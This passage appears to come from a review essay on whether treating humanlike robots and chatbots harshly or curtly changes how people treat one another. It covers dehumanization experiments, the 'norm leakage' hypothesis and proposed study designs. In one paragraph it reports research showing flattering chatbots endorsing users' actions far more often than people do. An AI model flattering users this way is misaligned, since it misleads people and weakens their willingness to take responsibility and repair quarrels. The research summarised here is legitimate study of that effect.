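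Kim and McGill asked 651 people to read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions, an AI that made complex medical diagnoses, or a simple program that analysed surveys. People who read about the therapist then rated human beings as slightly less human than the others did. Reading about the diagnostic AI, which was intelligent but not emotional, made no clear difference.

In another experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or bad at understanding emotions. They then rated how human a typical stranger was, from 0 for an object to 100 for a fully developed person. Those who read that AI was good at understanding emotions gave an average rating of 78, and the others gave 83. Everyone then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose which gift card they would like if they won a draw. In the first group, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared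 with 52 per cent in the second. Kim and McGill think the first group cared less about the workers, but an article that makes AI sound impressive might also improve people's opinion of a technology company.

In the last experiment, reported in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025), 331 people read about a company's virtual assistant and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human staff. They were less likely to donate if the assistant was described as having emotional skills.

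Participants in these experiments mostly watched a short video or read a description, and none of them mistreated a machine. The results still pose a problem for supporters of robot protection. Anderson argued that the case for treating a machine respectfully gets stronger the more human it seems. If Kim and McGill are right, a very humanlike robot could make people care less about one another even if everyone treats it well. Bryson had similarly argued that treating robots like people dehumanizes real people. A law against cruelty to robots might add to the problem if it encouraged people to think that robots have feelings, though Kim and McGill didn't test any law.

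Making robots seem as little sentient as possible, as Flattery proposes, would reduce both risks. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary of the research, gives slightly different advice, recommending that companies emphasise what AI can do that people can't and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. This follows from an experiment in which Kim and McGill told some participants that Atlas could also see X-rays and ultraviolet light. Among these participants the effect reversed, and those who watched Atlas dance rated human beings as more human than those who watched the parkour did.

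A robot with X-ray vision that cried when someone hit it might satisfy the LSE advice, but it wouldn't satisfy Flattery, because its owner might still get used to ignoring the cries.

Tey and colleagues found that people treated others worse after dealing with a bot they knew was a bot than after dealing with one they mistook for a person, as did Harrell and Traeger. These results don't show that reminding customers that a machine is a machine is risky, because an honest company can't pass a bot off as a person. It can only decide how humanlike to make a machine that everyone knows is a machine, which is closer to what Kim and McGill studied.

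### The norm leakage proposal

In 2026, Gu, Chen and colleagues combined these results into a broader hypothesis, called "norm leakage", in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. They propose that people develop habits of giving orders to chatbots and carry them over into how they talk to and judge one another. Older research on the theory that "computers are social actors" had emphasised the opposite influence, in which people apply manners learned with other people to machines.

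*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* explains that, on this theory, swearing at an AI assistant differs from swearing at a broken-down car because the assistant can imitate human intelligence. It concludes that the effect on how people behave in real life remains unclear.

Norm leakage doesn't require cruelty. Someone who types "shorter, and no jokes" to a chatbot isn't suppressing any sympathy, but he may get used to a partner that obeys at once and never needs an apology. If he then becomes curt with his human assistant at work, his behavior would fit Gu and colleagues' account even if Kant was wrong about how people become callous. Evidence for norm leakage therefore wouldn't by itself support the indirect robot argument, which concerns mistreatment.

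Gu and colleagues think flattering chatbots make the problem worse. They cite research in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In related experiments, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel. Those experiments also varied the machine's behaviour and didn't require participants to be rude to it.

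If conduct toward chatbots changes conduct toward people, those who use chatbots more should change more. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week study in which heavier users reported socialising less with real people, but the study had no comparison group without AI, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. They acknowledge that most of the evidence covers only short-term effects. Messaging apps already encourage people to be brief, and some users may practise patience with a chatbot instead of giving it orders.

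They also suggest that users may find blunt instructions more efficient. But Bernays and colleagues found that ChatGPT's work improved least when users took a neutral tone. Raters scored the improvement in its public statement at 2.84 out of 5 when users were neutral and 3.70 when they praised it. Anger worked nearly as well as praise, so users who care only about results wouldn't necessarily learn to be kind.

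Gu and colleagues don't think anyone owes politeness to a chatbot, but for the sake of other people, they want chatbots to stay calm but firm when users insult them and to say when a request is uncivil. Claude Fable 5 already tended to object to abuse in the tests by Guey and colleagues. Harrell and Traeger's results offer some indirect support for the proposal, since people were more cooperative with the next person after playing with a tit-for-tat partner, which answered defection with defection.

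A chatbot that objects to insults may also seem more human, which Kim and McGill would expect to lower people's regard for one another. Gu and colleagues partly anticipate this by calling for a clear boundary between human and machine, especially when a chatbot transfers a customer to a member of staff. The existing experiments don't show whether a chatbot could object to insults convincingly without also seeming to have hurt feelings. Researchers could test this by comparing a chatbot that says "That's an uncivil request" with one that says "That hurt me".

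### Children and the idea of a harmless outlet

Bernays, Tey, Kim, Harrell and their colleagues all studied adults, who have years of practice dealing with people. A child who gives Alexa orders may still be learning how to make requests. Gu and colleagues consider evidence about children especially important because highly accommodating AI might affect how children learn politeness, turn-taking and give-and-take. Young children may also be less sure than adults that a machine has no feelings, as the interviews in Osaka suggested.

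Still, children won't necessarily be affected more, because parents and teachers constantly correct them. A boy who barks orders at his teacher as he does at Alexa will soon be told to stop. Features such as Magic Word would make a good experiment possible. Researchers could give several hundred families the same speaker and switch the feature on in half the homes, chosen at random. After some months, teachers who didn't know which homes had it could record how often each child said "please". If the children with the feature were politer at school, this would show that manners practised on a machine carry over to people.

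Darling raised the opposite possibility, that violence against robots might give people a harmless outlet. Bernays and colleagues' results don't support this. If blaming ChatGPT had relieved people's irritation, the blame group should have written milder emails than the praise group, but their emails were harsher. Still, most people in the blame group probably had little irritation to relieve, since the researchers had told them to blame ChatGPT.

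To test fairly whether hitting a robot is an outlet for anger, researchers would first have to make all the participants angry, perhaps by having a stranger insult an essay they had written. They could then randomly assign some participants to hit a robot and others to sit quietly, and compare how the two groups treated the stranger. The quiet group is essential because anger fades anyway, so if both groups calmed down equally, hitting the robot would have made no difference. Even if it helped that day, it might become a bad habit if repeated for months.

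### An experiment that would test the claim

To test Flattery's premise directly, researchers would have to assign people to mistreat a lifelike robot repeatedly and then measure how they treated other people. They could lend each participant an identical robot dog for a month. One group would hit the robot every evening until it cried, a neutral group would spend the same amount of time on tasks such as checking its battery and recording its movements, and a third group would play with it kindly. Comparing the other groups with the neutral group would show whether cruelty had made people worse or kindness had made them better, which the reported comparison in the ChatGPT experiment can't show.

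Half the robots in each group should be silent. If Flattery is right about suppressed reactions, hitting a crying robot should do more harm than hitting a silent one. If both had the same effect, the cause might be the habit of hitting things, and removing the cries from robots wouldn't help.

Several weeks after the robots had gone back, the researchers would invite participants to what looked like an unrelated study and observe whether they helped a stranger, or how they shared real money with another person. The observers shouldn't know which group each participant had been in. The delay matters because participants in the existing experiments mostly dealt with or judged a person soon after dealing with the machine, when they might still have been in the same mood.

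The researchers should also measure how participants react to a robot's cries and to a recording of a person in pain, to see whether a weaker reaction to the robot carries over to the person. If participants stopped responding to the robot's cries but still responded normally to the person, Carruthers' idea of separability would be right, at least for robots. If they stopped responding to both but treated people just as well as before, only Kant's argument from a duty to oneself would still apply.

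The experiment would need many more people than Bernays and colleagues had. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d, or 400 people for a d of 0.2. With 38 per group, researchers would detect an effect the size of Tey's less than one time in five. Finding no difference with 400 per group would also be informative, because it would make any effect larger than about 0.14 unlikely.

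Keeping people in the cruel group would be difficult. At Darling's workshop, everyone at first refused to hurt a toy dinosaur. If the kindest participants dropped out, those who remained would have been harsher than the neutral group from the start, and cruelty would seem to have hardened them even if it had no effect. The researchers would therefore have to follow up everyone they assigned to the cruel group, including those who refused to hit the robot.

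An ethics committee might also object, because even if the robot feels nothing, hitting it would make some participants treat other people worse if the brutalization claim is true. A safer experiment would start with people who already abuse chatbots. A company could randomly give half of them a chatbot that ends the conversation when they become abusive, then invite everyone to a separate study a few months later. If the people given that chatbot treated others better than the rest did, the likely reason would be that they had spent less time abusing a chatbot, provided they hadn't moved to another one. The chatbot should end the conversation without comment, because a lecture about manners might itself improve their behaviour.
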